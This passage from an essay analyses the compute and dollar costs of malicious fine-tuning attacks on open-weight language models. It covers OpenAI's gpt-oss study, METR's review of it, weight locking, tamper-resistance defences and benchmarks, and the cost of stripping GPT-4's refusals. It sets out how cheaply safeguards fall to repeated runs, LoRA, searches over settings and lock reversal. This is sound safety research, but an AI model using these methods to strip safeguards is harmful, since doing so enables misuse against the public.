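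So OpenAI's software and data push M up relative to what most million-dollar attackers could achieve, while the small datasets and untried methods push it down. Nobody has measured either effect. I would guess that the software matters more in reinforcement learning and the missing data more in cybersecurity, but the study wasn't designed to separate the two effects.

### What the outside reviewers checked

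OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR reported in October 2025 that it had seen an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and preliminary results from an attack on o4-mini. OpenAI then took the reviewers' comments into account in its experiments on gpt-oss.

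In the review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. Reviewers could ask for another dataset or plot, but not for two months of work collecting new hacking challenges. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

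METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as highly urgent, and one of the six asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about the compute, machine-learning expertise and data access of low-resource actors. METR considers this done and points to the paper's threat model, which describes an attacker with strong infrastructure and seven figures to spend. Perhaps "low-resource" means poorer than a leading AI company. If it means poor in the ordinary sense, the threat model doesn't describe that attacker. OpenAI also reports that it clarified these assumptions, but it left the cost estimates for this item to later.

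METR's table and text give different counts of how many of its 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. The table lists eight as implemented: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional evaluations, one of three requests for information, and zero of one on mitigation. The text gives nine, citing the model card, but the nine in the card are high-urgency recommendations from all the reviewers. Together, the reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of them high-urgency, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the high-urgency ones.

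These changes improved the biology test. ProtocolQA was especially important because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If a tuned gpt-oss had passed it, the model would have been hard to describe as safely below High. OpenAI fixed an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance, then ran all the models again. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI also added training data aimed at the skill being tested. The tuned model still fell short of the experts, which is better evidence of the model's limits than a low score without that training would have been.

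METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High, and it classifies this urgent recommendation as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore don't know T or how much OpenAI spent trying to reach it. They can check that the tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 itself was below High.

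### Money from more than one source

OpenAI's threat model covers one attacker with one budget. METR notes that nobody asked it to consider an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights. Even if the start-up has no bad intentions, a malicious user could download its model, remove any remaining refusals for a few dollars, and benefit from training that cost far more than seven figures.

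This weakens the claim that assuming a large budget also covers everyone with less money. The malicious user in METR's example has little money but uses a model that others spent a lot to train. The budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed doesn't account for the total that several parties might spend one after another.

OpenAI could answer that the start-up's model is a new release, which the start-up should test. That is a reasonable division of responsibility, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, who can't take them back and has no say in whether later developers run any tests. If biotechnology firms are likely to build on the model, the developer might want to include at least one large round of ordinary scientific training in its worst case, even if no criminal could pay for it.

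### Later releases

Some developers have left malicious fine-tuning out of their risk assessments. Meta left it out when it assessed Code World Model, an earlier open-weight coding model, reasoning that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That amounts to assuming that attackers have a training budget of zero. The assumption is hard to defend because people without this expertise can download models that someone else has modified. Meta did describe fine-tuning as a valuable direction and said it intended to explore it.

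Meta's next notable open release, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion parameters and came out on August 10, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks under preparedness. Ratings in these categories can help someone choose a model, but a rating alone doesn't show how much training, if any, the developer allowed a simulated attacker.

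Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, came closer to OpenAI's approach when it released its Inkling models in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists three kinds of testing: internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities". That summary gives no cost or number of GPU-hours for the study. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, mentions that testers used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what Inkling could do without its safeguards. Such versions could cost very little to make, and they don't show how much a million dollars of training would improve Inkling's capabilities.

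Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab asked mainly whether its release would add risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, though it calls a favourable answer "important but not sufficient". Under this standard, the threshold T rises whenever someone else publishes a more capable model. It rose during OpenAI's own tests, when Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI relied on those models in concluding that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

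OpenAI's comparison was at least cautious in one respect, because OpenAI ran an expensive fine-tuning attack on gpt-oss but not on the competing models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the competitors. If someone had spent as much on Kimi K2, gpt-oss would probably have looked less dangerous. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could carry open models past the High threshold without any single release looking responsible. Testing with a larger attacker budget doesn't solve that problem unless the developer compares the result with a fixed threshold as well as with other models.

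For some newer models, a developer may not need the expensive test. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete software exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so they have an interest in criticizing its safeguards. By comparison, gpt-oss couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided, even after malicious fine-tuning. If a developer's threshold is the ability to build working exploits without human help, GLM-5.3 crosses it without any fine-tuning.

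## The case for setting the budget relative to the cost of building a model

The same $1 million is much larger relative to the training cost of some models than others. It would pay for about a sixth of the GPU time that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. By the formulas in the first section, training a 7-billion-parameter research model on 550 billion tokens costs about $48,000, so $1 million would pay for 20 such training runs. An attacker with that much money doesn't need to break the research model's safeguards, because they can train a similar model that has none.

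A safeguard built into the weights can raise the cost of misuse only until the attacker would do better to build another model. Strengthening the safeguard beyond that point achieves nothing, so the budget is limited to a share of what a replacement would cost. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who has full access to the weights but won't spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, because with that much compute they could train their own model without safeguards. Setting the budget as a ratio of compute also means the evaluator doesn't have to forecast GPU prices.

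### Locking the weights

In a May 2026 paper, Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple worked out the computing requirements in more detail. They want a published model to take few computing resources to run but many to fine-tune. A computer running a model can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but during training it has to keep them in memory or compute them again. The team therefore replaces certain blocks of the model with long chains of thin layers that compute nearly the same function. The modified model has about as many parameters as the original, but fine-tuning it takes much more memory and time, even for harmless purposes.

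Their argument involves four costs:

- C_attack is the compute that the attacker can spend.
- C_lock is what the developer spends, once, to convert the model into its locked form.
- C_distill is the cost of building a comparable unlocked model by training it to imitate the locked model's outputs.
- C_pretrain is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch.

According to research that Sakamoto and colleagues cite, distilling a model (C_distill) takes the same order of magnitude of compute as pretraining one (C_pretrain). No lock can stop an attacker who has enough compute for either. Sakamoto and colleagues measure the strength of a lock by its locking factor, κ. If κ is 10, then for any task, the most efficient way to reach a given score takes at least ten times as many GPU-hours as the most efficient way with the original model. This total includes failed trials when an attacker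 has to try several settings before one works.

The paper recommends a different route for each range of budgets:

| Attacker's budget | Rational route |
|---|---|
| Below C_lock, or only one task in mind | fine-tune the locked model directly |
| Above C_lock, with several tasks in mind | undo the lock, then fine-tune the recovered model |
| Above C_distill or C_pretrain | distil or pretrain a new model |

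C_lock is one of the boundaries because undoing the lock takes about as much compute as applying it. The attacker reverses the developer's procedure by training ordinary blocks to imitate the locked ones.

Here is an example with invented round numbers. Suppose that fine-tuning the original model takes 10 GPU-hours per task, and the lock raises this to 100. Applying the lock took 1,000 GPU-hours, and undoing it takes the same. Distilling a new model takes 50,000 and pretraining one takes 100,000. For n tasks, the attacker pays:

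- 100n GPU-hours to fine-tune the locked model directly
- 1,000 + 10n to undo the lock first
- 50,000 + 10n to distil a new model first

An attacker with 500 GPU-hours can only fine-tune the locked model directly, and has enough compute for five tasks. An attacker with 5,000 GPU-hours should still fine-tune directly for up to eleven tasks, but for twelve, undoing the lock takes less compute (1,120 GPU-hours instead of 1,200).

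An attacker with 60,000 GPU-hours would waste compute by distilling a new model, because undoing the lock takes 49,000 fewer GPU-hours. Distilling is nonetheless the rational route at that budget, according to the paper. The threshold makes more sense as a ceiling on what any lock can achieve, because even if nobody could undo this one, the attacker would never need more than 50,000 GPU-hours plus the usual compute for fine-tuning.

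Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the "several tasks" may belong to several people, since one attacker can undo the lock and share the recovered model. Twelve strangers with one task each would then get as much use from it as one attacker with twelve tasks. People already share thousands of stripped models, so it seems safer to assume that someone will pay to undo the lock once and everyone else will use the result.

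The team tested a locked version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Undoing the lock took 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with 6.3 × 10^18 to apply it. One ordinary fine-tuning run took about a fiftieth as much as undoing the lock. The recovered model was still improving when the experiment ended, so a full recovery would take more compute. An attacker would probably also lack the text that the developer used for locking, and when the team substituted ordinary web text, it recovered a worse model for the same compute. But these figures are for one way of undoing the lock, and someone might find another that takes less compute.

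Directly fine-tuning the locked model cost at least 6.4 times as many operations as reaching the same result with the original. In GPU time, with unoptimised software, it cost 109 times as much. Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a single task has no reason to undo the lock. That follows if the true factor is near 6.4, in which case undoing it pays off from the tenth task. But undoing the lock costs about 50 ordinary runs, and the fine-tuning itself adds one more, so κ can't be much above 51 for a single task. If direct fine-tuning really costs 109 times as much, the attacker should undo the lock straight away. (This comparison is rough, because the 50 counts operations and leaves out the cost of running the locked model to get outputs to imitate.)

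The locked model also did worse than the original on most benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's score on MMLU fell from 73.0 to 58.1. Sakamoto and colleagues expect that a developer who spent more on locking and used the model's own training data would lose less performance.

An attack's share of pretraining compute also depends on which pretraining run the evaluator uses for comparison. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that undoing the lock takes about a fifth of the compute that a well-known 2022 rule recommends for pretraining a model of this size. Developers often train small models for much longer than the rule recommends. The team trained its own 0.6-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and undoing the lock takes only 1.5% of that. This is about 5 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $16 at the illustrative $3 per GPU-hour.

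### What tamper-resistance studies test

Most tamper-resistance studies test attacks that use far less compute than a significant fraction of pretraining. Researchers usually measure the size of these attacks in steps, where one step is one update to the model's parameters after it processes a batch of examples. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit. They trained models to withstand simulated attacks, a method they call TAR, then tested them against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of steps.

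*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the biology-filtering study described earlier, allowed much more. Its longest attack took about 9 H100-hours. Pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens takes 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 16,000 H100-hours at the same 40% utilisation, so the attack used about 0.055% as much compute as pretraining. Running the classifier that filtered the data used an estimated 0.83% of the training compute, about 15 times as much as the attack.

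To convert a budget stated only in steps into GPU-hours, we need measured running times. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some in an appendix to *TokenBuncher*, the study of harmful reinforcement learning cited earlier. Their supervised attacks ran for 500 steps and took 1.00 H200-hours on a 3-billion-parameter model, 1.50 on a 7-billion one and 1.83 on an 8-billion one. Their reinforcement learning attacks ran for 100 steps and took 1.33 to 1.83 hours on the same models. They also estimate the compute used for attacks in other studies, including a 2024 defence by Rosati and colleagues.

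The table compares these attacks with the 16,000 GPU-hours that O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining would take:

| Study | Stated budget | GPU-hours | Share of 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | about 9 | 0.055% |
| Feng and colleagues | 500 supervised or 100 RL steps | 1.00 to 1.83 | 0.006% to 0.011% |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 steps | 1 to 2, if model and batch sizes resemble Feng and colleagues' | about 0.01% |
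| Rosati and colleagues | 2,500 LoRA steps | 0.43 | under 0.003% |

Many companies train models on trillions of tokens, and for those models the shares would be even smaller. The conversion for Tamirisa and colleagues is the least certain, because the compute per step depends on the model's size and the amount of text in each batch. Ranking attacks by number of steps can even put them in the wrong order. By Feng and colleagues' figures, the 2,500 steps in Rosati and colleagues' study, which used LoRA, took 0.43 hours on an A100, while 195 steps of training the whole model in another study took 1.08 hours on an A800, a closely related chip.

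Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of pretraining compute, and they test an attacker who spends roughly 0.01% of it. Their results don't show what would happen at 0.1% or 1%. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attack defences against fine-tuning, the best ones hold for only several hundred steps, even though the original papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. They also think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the attack burdensome enough.

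Defenders train against short attacks partly because simulating long ones takes a lot of compute. TAR simulates a new attack every time it updates the defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes reusing each simulated attack for many updates, which leaves the defender enough compute to simulate longer ones. In the paper's theory, a defender trains against an attack of T_train steps and then faces a real one of T_test steps. The defender estimates which parameter changes would keep the model safe after the attack, and the bound on the error in that estimate grows with T_test − T_train.

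In the paper's experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 91% of harmful requests on one benchmark succeeded after an attack when the model was defended with TAR, compared with 18% when it was defended with the new method. With other attack data, the new method's figure rose to 71%. Like the studies before it, the paper states its attack budgets in steps. No defender in these studies simulates an attack with a budget close to 1% of pretraining, which for O'Brien and colleagues' models would be about 180,000 of their steps.

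Even a large locking factor adds little compute when the original attack needs so little. If a lock multiplied the compute for Feng and colleagues' longest attack by 51, the attack would take about 93 GPU-hours and cost $280. That is only 0.6% of the 16,000 GPU-hours.

A budget expressed as a share of training compute also does not cover attacks that supply the missing knowledge without training. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose training data had been filtered to remove certain biology could still answer questions about it when the relevant text was in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A separate defence helped against attacks of this kind, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents.

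### A million dollars or 1% to 10% of training

In an online forum discussion of Rosati and colleagues' defence, a commenter noted that the paper tested attacks using one pass over 10,000 samples, and called this a tiny budget relative to pretraining. The commenter suggested that the budget could be at least $1 million, and maybe much more, if the threat was the open-source community unlocking models. For China or large terrorist groups, the commenter thought it should probably be closer to 1% to 10% of the cost of training a model from scratch. The commenter had considered how to defend against groups that well funded and saw no promising way to do it.

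One of the paper's authors agreed that this point was critical. The author had no particular attacker in mind, described the paper's attacks as "baby" sized, and said researchers still had to work out how the strength of a defence relates to the budget needed to overcome it. Such defences would not affect groups that could train a model from scratch, but the author still thought it worthwhile to stop everyone with less money. The author imagined a future in which models cost billions or trillions of dollars and governments can trace large training runs. An attacker then could not train a replacement unnoticed, so a defence that held almost up to the cost of training from scratch would be valuable.

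Based on Feng and colleagues' estimate, Rosati and colleagues' attack would cost about $1.30 at $3 per GPU-hour. The commenter's figure of $1 million is about 770,000 times as much. The commenter gave no evidence for it, but a community would plausibly spend far more than one hobbyist, since everyone can use the result.

The commenter evidently meant the percentage to describe richer attackers than the $1 million did, but for many models it gives a smaller budget:

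| Model | Cost of training at $3 per GPU-hour | 1% to 10% of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models | $48,000 | $480 to $4,800 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $6.3 million | $63,000 to $630,000 |
| A model with a $1 billion training run (invented) | $1 billion | $10 million to $100 million |

Even 10% of the cost of training gpt-oss-120b is less than the $1 million suggested for the open-source community. A government budget set as a percentage of training cost exceeds that $1 million only for models that cost more than $10 million to train (at 10%) or $100 million (at 1%). But the amount of money a hostile government has doesn't depend on the size of the model. A percentage can show when a safeguard stops mattering, but a realistic budget also has to reflect how much money attackers have.

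The author's scenario is most convincing for the billion-dollar model. Few attackers could afford to build a replacement, so a strong safeguard could help a lot. But to stop attackers who can spend 1% of the training cost, the safeguard would have to withstand $10 million of fine-tuning, whereas the strongest attack in the studies above cost about $27.

### When the replacement is cheap or free

The ratio depends on the replacement that takes the least compute, which may need much less than pretraining. The earlier figures for instruction tuning a base model come from three projects that Feng and colleagues list: 500 H100-hours for the Allen Institute's Tulu 3-8B, 1,024 for a 7-billion-parameter model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and 2,560 A100-hours for Microsoft's Orca-13B. Their own attacks took 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours.

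Feng and colleagues assume that their attacker can't afford instruction tuning from scratch. At $3 per GPU-hour, this means the attacker can pay $5.50 but not $1,500. Some attackers might lack the data or skill for instruction tuning, but probably few would lack $1,500. If the developer has also published a base model without the safeguard, the 500 GPU-hours needed for instruction tuning are a better estimate of the ceiling on the attacker's budget than the cost of pretraining. Those 500 GPU-hours are about 3% of the 16,000 in the earlier table.

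The ceiling can also fall to zero when attackers can download a similar model that lacks the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues published an unfiltered version of their model alongside the filtered ones so that other researchers could compare them. Anyone who wants the removed knowledge can download the unfiltered version and skip the 9 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. This is harmless in their case because they trained small models and tested them on proxy questions that aren't dangerous in themselves. But attackers can also skip the fine-tuning whenever another developer releases a model of similar ability with no safeguard, or someone removes a model's safeguard and shares the result.

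In the invented example, a freely available substitute removes the 50,000 GPU-hours from the third route. The attacker then needs 10 GPU-hours for a task, less than it would take to fine-tune the locked model or undo the lock. The developer's training compute hasn't changed, but the lock no longer protects anything. An evaluator who set the budget at 1% of that training compute would be testing an attack that nobody has a reason to carry out.

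Defenders of the ratio can reply that the release then adds little danger, because attackers already have the substitute. This reply is fair if the substitute is equally good at the dangerous task, and not just on general benchmarks. But the ceiling then depends on what everyone else has released, and a developer can't know before release how long that ceiling will last. The most capable open model might have no substitute for a few months and then have several.

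Setting the budget relative to the cost of building a model has a more basic problem when evaluators want to know how dangerous a model could become. An attacker who can afford to train a model from scratch has no use for one with a safeguard that is expensive to break. But if the safeguard is cheap to break, or the model never refused in the first place, the attacker can take the free weights and spend the whole budget on capability training. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who couldn't train a comparable model, but even one who had the means to do so would save money by starting from gpt-oss.

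Suppose an attacker has $10 million and wants a model like gpt-oss-120b with an added dangerous skill. If the weights had not been released, training the model would cost $6.3 million in GPU time and leave $3.7 million for the skill. Because they were released, the attacker can spend almost the full $10 million on the skill, or 2.7 times as much. The benefit is smaller for richer attackers. Someone with $100 million would have $93.7 million left after training the model themselves, so the free weights would increase their spending on the skill by only about 7%.

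## What published attack costs include and leave out

The small and large figures compared so far don't measure the same thing. "A few dollars" is usually the price of one training run, the one that worked. "Seven figures" is what OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend on GPU time. The cost of the whole effort is

total = data + runs × (training + checking) + staff + serving

where the runs include the failed ones, checking means measuring whether the attack worked, and serving means running the finished model afterwards. Most published prices for refusal removal cover the training term for a single run.

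### A bill that includes the data

An early study of refusal removal, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), included more of the work in its cost estimate. Zhan, Fang and colleagues attacked a closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the training that had taught GPT-4 to refuse. After fine-tuning on 340 examples, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 95% of 59 test prompts, up from 7%, and its MMLU score barely changed.

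| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing harmful prompts | $135 |
| Generating answers with an uncensored Llama 2 70B | about $2 |
| Discarding harmless answers | about $43 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-4 | $63 |
| Total | about $243 |

Zhan and colleagues report $180 for the first three steps together. The $2 and $43 were calculated from their unit prices, such as 8 cents to classify each answer. Data therefore made up about three-quarters of the cost.

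Two of the entries are rough. Research assistants wrote 78 prompts in about an hour, at $17 an hour, and the other 520 came from an existing research dataset. Zhan and colleagues included the cost of writing those 520 too. An attacker who downloaded them instead would pay about $125 in total. The GPT-4 entry is a guess. OpenAI had no public price for tuning GPT-4, so the team multiplied the GPT-3.5 price by 30.

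Training an open-weight model on the same data would cost almost nothing. The 340 examples contain 87,743 tokens, and the $63 training cost corresponds to three passes over them. Three passes on a 70-billion-parameter model take 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP, or about five minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation, which costs 24 cents at an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour. The data would still cost $180, though Volkov avoided most of that cost by reusing existing examples.

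The bill covers one successful run. Zhan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on smaller portions of the data, but they didn't count the extra GPT-4 runs. They also left out the benchmark tests, their own time and the expert who judged the test answers. They wanted to estimate the cost of replicating the attack, and their estimate is reasonable for someone copying a published method but too low for someone who has to develop one. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, two days of a skilled person's time cost $1,600, more than six times the bill.

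### Why one run is not enough

Leaving out the other runs matters because the same attack can give different results, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated attacks on the defences by Rosati and colleagues and by Tamirisa and colleagues, using the original teams' models, software and settings. They ran each attack five times, each with a different random seed, the number that determines how the training examples are shuffled.

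Tamirisa and colleagues designed their defence to keep a model's score at chance (25%) on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. In the original study, two of the three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts with each attack raised the score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The original results fell within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate reports of single attempts. Against Rosati and colleagues' defence, the most successful of five attempts left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one at two of three training speeds.

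The extra attempts are cheap. Qi and colleagues estimate that each attack on Tamirisa and colleagues' defence took between 4.4 × 10^17 and 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the largest attack costs about $2, so five attempts cost about $10.

If each run independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% for five runs and 99.99% for forty, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts with α = 1. An evaluator who tries once will usually conclude that the defence holds, even though an attacker needs only five runs on average to break it.

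Changing the settings can matter as much as repeating the run. Qi and colleagues compared two attacks that each took 8.8 × 10^17 FLOP and differed only in how the size of the updates changed during training. One gave erratic results and sometimes failed, while the other consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. A LoRA attack that used slightly less compute also broke the defence, as Tamirisa and colleagues had already found. But only 2 of their 28 test attacks used LoRA, and their headline result was an average over all 28, whereas an attacker would choose LoRA.

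*TamperBench* searches for attack settings systematically. It runs 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, using the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. The trials vary in length from 16 to 1,024 steps and in learning rate by a factor of up to 1,000. The search covered 21 models and eight of the study's nine attacks, for a total of 6,720 trials.

From each set of 40, the researchers picked the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, a search can find settings that damage the model so much that it would be of little use to an attacker. For example, under one attack, the MMLU-Pro score of the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18%. Even with the limit, the most harmful attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

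Outcomes vary widely even after a search. The researchers tuned one defence on Qwen3-8B against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. The defended model scored 0.07 after that attack and at least 0.82 after a full-strength one. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best of 70 trials reached about 0.63 with 64 harmful examples and about 0.70 with 3,000. Adding data helped more in that test than letting the search try other training algorithms, which didn't help.

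One attack was run without a search for stronger versions because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack. Its effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters was comparatively mild. The attack itself may be weak, or a search of 40 trials might have found a stronger version.

*TamperBench* doesn't report a total in GPU-hours. If each trial took as long as the attacks in *Token Buncher*, 40 trials would take 40 to 73 GPU-hours and cost $120 to $220. That's still cheap, but 40 times the cost of the one run the attacker keeps.

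For capability training, searching for good settings uses much more of the budget. One million dollars pays for one $1 million run or 40 runs at $25,000 each. An attacker would probably search with short runs and save most of the money for a long one, but the settings that work best in short runs may not work best in long ones. Failed runs can be expensive too. Cheng and colleagues' three failed reinforcement learning runs used about 60% as many GPU-hours as the successful run on the same model. A budget that covers only one full run therefore assumes that the attacker's first attempt succeeds.

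The number of trials an attacker needs also depends on skill. Kuo and colleagues tested attacks that did not use fine-tuning and found that ten well-chosen edited versions had a higher success rate than 20 chosen at random, which on average achieved 60% of the full search's success rate. A budget stated only in GPU-hours does not show this difference.

### Checking, development and serving

A search works only if the attacker can tell which trial succeeded, and checking can take longer than training. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies a different attack, in which someone slips harmful examples into data that others will use for fine-tuning, but it reports its compute use in unusual detail. In its full-size Llama experiments, training with a quick numerical check took about 40 minutes, and the total rose to about three hours when the researchers also had the model generate answers to measure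 how often the attack succeeded.

In the same study, developing the attack took far more compute than running it once. One complete optimisation took about 76 GPU-hours, which the researchers price at $75 to $150. All the reported experiments took 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours, and unreported preliminary work roughly doubled that, bringing the total to 130 to 210 times the compute for one optimisation. Much of that total went on comparisons that an attacker could skip, so an attacker would need somewhere between 76 GPU-hours and the full amount. Someone copying the finished method would need close to 76.

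Few studies keep complete records of their compute. Zloczower and colleagues tested 2,016 saved versions of their models, each on 1,000 harmful prompts and 600 capability questions. They chose not to report total GPU-hours because their recorded training times left out some of the generation, judging and defence-building, so a total based on those times would have looked precise but been too low.

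The attacker may also have to pay to run the finished model. At the illustrative price, running Kimi K2 on eight GPUs for a month would cost about $17,000, more than nine times the cost of Hadetskyi and colleagues' entire 24-model study at the same price. An attacker who only uploads the weights avoids this expense, because the people who download them pay for their own hardware. Running costs matter more to someone who uses the model heavily, for example to make hundreds of attempts at each hacking task.

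### Counting FLOP instead of dollars

Dollar figures go out of date and are hard to compare. Zhan and colleagues assumed $6.50 an hour for an A100 in 2023, while the estimate in *Pick Your Poison* implies $1 to $2 an hour for a newer, faster H200. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring attack cost in FLOP, but it studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests without changing its weights.

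Researchers usually report the share of jailbreaks that succeed within a fixed number of attempts. A ten-attempt test gives a 100% success rate whether every jailbreak works on the first attempt or the tenth. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure the computational effort needed to break a system, which security engineers call the work factor. They add up the operations used by the target model, by any model used to assist the attack, and by the model that judges each attempt. They plot the share of requests that succeed against the average FLOP used per request.

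Two attacks on one 8-billion-parameter model without safety training succeeded on every request within ten attempts. One fills in ready-made templates, and the other optimises the prompt step by step. The optimising attack needed 6.4 times as much compute to succeed on half the requests, a difference the success rate alone doesn't show.

Ehghaghi and colleagues give three reasons for choosing FLOP as their unit. A FLOP count doesn't depend on the GPU or on how well the software is set up. It puts different operations, such as optimising a prompt and judging an answer, on one scale. And anyone can convert it to GPU-hours, energy or dollars by applying a factor for the hardware or the rental contract, so the researchers expect rankings in FLOP to hold in those measures too.

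The third reason is weaker for fine-tuning, because the conversion factor can differ between two attacks on the same hardware. An attack that uses reinforcement learning can take fewer FLOP than a supervised one and still cost more, because GPUs are slow at generating text. Sakamoto and colleagues' lock also raised the GPU time for fine-tuning much more than the number of operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOP may not reflect limits such as memory bandwidth, delays and how well the work can be spread over many chips. A FLOP count also leaves out the time GPUs sit idle, and it excludes labour and purchased data, which made up most of Zhan and colleagues' bill.

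The basic method still applies. An evaluator can add up the FLOP for every trial in a search, including failed trials and judging, and plot the highest harmfulness reached so far against that running total. Readers could then see whether harmfulness was still rising when the budget ran out.

Average cost per request doesn't carry over so well. A jailbreaker may have to pay again for each new request, whereas someone who fine-tunes the model pays once and can then ask as many questions as they like. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the optimising attack had used about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per request by the time half the requests had succeeded, and the template attack about 2.3 × 10^13. Qi and colleagues estimate 9.0 × 10^16 FLOP for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples. That equals the optimising attack on about 225 requests, or the template attack on about 3,900.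 With a 40-trial search, both numbers are 40 times as large. (This is only a rough comparison, since the models differ and the jailbreaks had succeeded on only half the requests.)

For fine-tuning attacks, FLOP is a useful addition to GPU-hours and dollars but a poor replacement for them. Dollar figures also need care. $1 million is about 4,100 times Zhan and colleagues' $243, but the two figures measure different things, so the ratio doesn't show how much harder capability training is than refusal removal.

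| Item | Zhan and colleagues' bill, 2023 | OpenAI's seven-figure attacker, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure is | estimated cost of repeating one attack | GPU budget an attacker is assumed to have |
| Final training run | counted: $63, at a guessed price | within the budget; OpenAI's actual spending not disclosed |
| Failed runs and search | omitted | within the budget if run on GPUs; OpenAI's own cost not disclosed |
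| Data | counted: $180 | omitted: attacker assumed able to collect it |
| Staff | prompt-writing and filtering counted; researchers' time omitted | omitted: expertise assumed |
| Training software | included in the service's price | omitted: strong infrastructure assumed |
| Checking results | omitted | GPU time could come from the budget; OpenAI's own cost not disclosed |
| Serving the model | omitted | not specified |
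| Total FLOP | not disclosed | not disclosed |

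## How much capability additional training compute buys

Whether $1 million buys an attacker much more than $100 depends on the shape of C(b), the best score that a budget of b dollars can reach. An evaluator who spends $10,000 has nearly found the worst case if the curve has flattened by then, but has badly underestimated it if the curve is still climbing at $1 million. The best measurements of such curves come from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

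### What levelling off looks like

Researchers usually plot a model's score against training compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a plot means diminishing returns, since each further point of improvement takes more compute than the last. If the curve levels off, even doubling the compute adds almost nothing to the score.

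Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring these curves on Nvidia GB200s, which are newer than H100s. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 similar problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

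R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the share that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

For their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the fit gives a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. Those numbers are enough to calculate what each budget buys:

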